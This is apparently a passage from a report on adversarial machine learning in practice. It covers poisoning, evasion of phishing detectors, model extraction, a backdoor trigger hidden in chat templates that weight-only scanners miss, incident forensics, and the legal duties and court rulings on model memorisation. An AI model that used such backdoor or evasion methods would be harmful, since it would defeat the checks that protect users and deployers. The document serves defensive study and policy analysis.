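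In Shanghai, two people bought face photographs on the black market, used software to make them blink and move, and fed the videos to a tax office's face recognition system. Their invoice fraud brought in $77 million. By 2024 criminals could buy ProKYC, a tool that produces fake identity documents and deepfake selfie videos. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) forecasts more attacks of this kind. Training a model to resist pixel changes of up to 8/255 would do little to stop them.

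Criminals and pranksters have also poisoned models, mainly ones that keep learning from what outsiders send. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and Twitter users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. On VirusTotal, a service where security companies share suspicious files, someone uploaded many variants of one ransomware program. Several companies then classified the files as ransomware, even though most of the files wouldn't run. Investigators noticed the burst of uploads and found that all the files had the same compile time.

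In the incident closest to a backdoored model, model files on Hugging Face carried ordinary malware that gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded them, but the weights contained no trigger.

### Phishing pages that fooled a detector

The best evidence that criminals use adversarial examples comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. The detector sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases, and that the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The original study is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). According to their slides, there were about 9,000 uncertain cases in July 2022 and the researchers looked closely at only a small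 subset, so 100 in 4,600 is not a reliable attack rate.

According to ATLAS, pages with altered logos got past the component that recognises brands, but other parts of the system still flagged them. But Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, obtained other pages that had evaded a security company's detector and reached users. They tested some of these on 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude, but some of the well-made ones deceived most participants, including IT experts.

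### Tests on live services

The tests on commercial vision services and the extraction of whole books from commercial language models show that stronger methods also work outside the laboratory. ATLAS lists other examples. In one, a team at Berkeley trained a model to copy commercial translation services, using the services' own translations. The team used the copy to compute adversarial sentences, then sent them to Google Translate and Systran. The services changed words the team had chosen, produced vulgar text or dropped sentences.

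Other exercises show how an attacker could tamper with a model. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet. Outsiders could write to about 70% of them, and the open ones contained more than 1,000 different AI models. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu hid a trigger in the chat template, the part of a model file that arranges a user's message before the model receives it. This worked on 18 models without changing their weights, so a scanner that examines only the weights would miss it.

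These exercises show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has a reason to carry it out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises this objection to many supposedly real-world cases. In some of them, academics attacked production systems without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack those systems.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

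Apruzzese and colleagues argue that criminals choose the cheapest method that works, and that research on gradient attacks therefore gives a misleading picture of the threat. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations.

In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so using fewer queries can take longer, and a criminal may care more about time. Yet among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

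Real systems are also harder to probe than a single model. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and the first few are meant to stop bulk attempts such as query attacks. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer learns little from each attempt. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query.

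This argument is weaker for a cloud API, which immediately answers anyone with an account. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also suggests that attackers without access to gradients could use random search, as SimBA and Square Attack do.

The opposing view is that sophisticated attacks are rarely found because they leave little evidence. A transfer attack may be one ordinary-looking upload, and a query that extracts a training record may look like any other. The phishing study would miss some attacks because it took its cases from the queue of pages the detector was unsure about, and a page optimised until the detector confidently accepted it would never enter that queue. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for research on forensics.

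Attackers also have more to gain as models are given more authority. An attacker could profit from fooling a classifier that approves insurance payments on its own, but would gain little from fooling one that only advises a radiologist. Some organisations already send millions of queries when the reward is large enough. ATLAS records that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy the abilities of Anthropic's Claude. That is about 670 queries per account, roughly twice the median number that the RayS attack needed to fool an ImageNet classifier. However, these companies weren't looking for errors, and Anthropic detected their activity.

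The cases documented so far support Apruzzese and colleagues' account of how criminals behave, but they are much weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has looked for systematically.

### What incident data could settle the question

To estimate how often requests contain optimised perturbations, a provider would need to check a random sample of all its requests, including those the model answered confidently. If it checked 3,000 and found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of requests contained a perturbation its checks could detect. A rare but damaging attack could still be missing from the sample, so the provider should also investigate every error that led to a serious loss.

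Investigators would need the original upload, the model version, the scores and any earlier queries from related accounts. If they can find the unaltered picture, they can subtract it from the upload. An L∞ attack often leaves many differences close to ±ε, whereas cropping or blurring would not. A long run of nearly identical images suggests a query attack, while an image that pushes several public models towards the same unlikely answer suggests a transfer attack. If most successful evasions were crops, blurs and borrowed photographs, even when the model was confident in its answer, that would support Apruzzese and colleagues.

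Extraction needs a different test. If the hospital had planted invented letters in the training data to audit the provider's privacy claim, it could also watch for those letters elsewhere. If one appeared, investigators would still have to rule out ordinary theft of the files.

MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) announced a website for sharing AI incidents. Readers can learn about new attack methods from such reports, but they can't tell how common an attack is without knowing how many requests were checked. Providers that keep every upload to check for attacks must also protect the stored files, which can include patients' scans.

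### Who is responsible for what

Large cloud companies publish how they divide responsibility with their customers. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its services, and the customer is responsible for how it uses them. For a ready-made service such as Rekognition, the customer's responsibilities include its data, its account permissions and its compliance with the law.

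Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI separates the platform that runs the AI model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. A customer that runs its own AI model on rented machines has the most responsibility. One that buys a finished assistant has much less, but must still control access and train its staff.

In the X-ray service, the cloud provider would patch the servers, separate customers from one another and keep error correction on. The model's developer would check the training scans and measure how well the classifier resists attacks. The hospital would protect its account key and decide which answers a radiologist must review. One company may be both provider and developer.

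These schemes don't set a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum ε for privacy. A hospital that wants either has to negotiate it, along with notice of model changes and access to logs after an incident. To decide which risks matter most, it could use a tool such as the one Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) propose in *FRAME*. The tool combines success rates from published research with a questionnaire about the system and a particular attacker. Many of those rates come from laboratories, so they may not hold on a live service.

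### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places the main security duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider and the owner of the servers may be different companies. A hospital that uses the system is a "deployer", with separate duties such as human oversight and monitoring.

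Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model

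A backdoor can fall under either kind of poisoning. Flipping a bit in a running model fits neither as well, but Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's outputs. The article doesn't prescribe a perturbation budget, a particular test or a value of ε for differential privacy. The words "where appropriate" leave room for judgement, so a provider will need to document why its measures fit the risks.

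These duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and some kinds of biometric identification. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An X-ray classifier sold as a medical device would normally belong to the second group.

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues describes its guidance as voluntary and states that it creates no legal requirement. A provider can use the report's categories to plan tests, but following them doesn't prove compliance with Article 15.

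### Whether a model contains a copy

Courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model's weights can contain copies of protected works. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce them in recognisable form. The regional court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this counted as reproduction, even though the parameters are only numbers.

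The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining didn't cover this memorisation. The exception allows copying for analysis, whereas the model retained the works themselves. The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main copyright claims about training and outputs during the trial, so the High Court didn't decide whether the training was lawful. The court instead decided whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the UK. It accepted that an intangible object could be an infringing copy, but held that this model wasn't one because it didn't store or reproduce Getty's works. Getty won only a limited trademark claim about watermarks in some generated images,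 and later received permission to appeal on the copyright question.

The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. The Munich court had evidence of outputs that matched the lyrics. By the time the London court ruled, no claim about copied outputs remained in its case. The London court's finding that the model stored no works may not hold for every picture, since Carlini and colleagues had extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion.

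### Whether a model contains personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting personal data from it directly and of obtaining such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Both tests take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

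The Board's list of things a developer can test includes resistance to membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction and regurgitation of training data. Earlier in 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority had argued that a language model doesn't itself store personal data, although its outputs may contain some.

Under the Board's approach, a low average leakage rate wouldn't be enough to show that the hospital's letter-writing model is anonymous. If a doctor could easily retrieve even one real patient's diagnosis, the hospital would have difficulty calling the model anonymous. The hospital would then need a legal basis for using the model, even if it had deleted the original letters.
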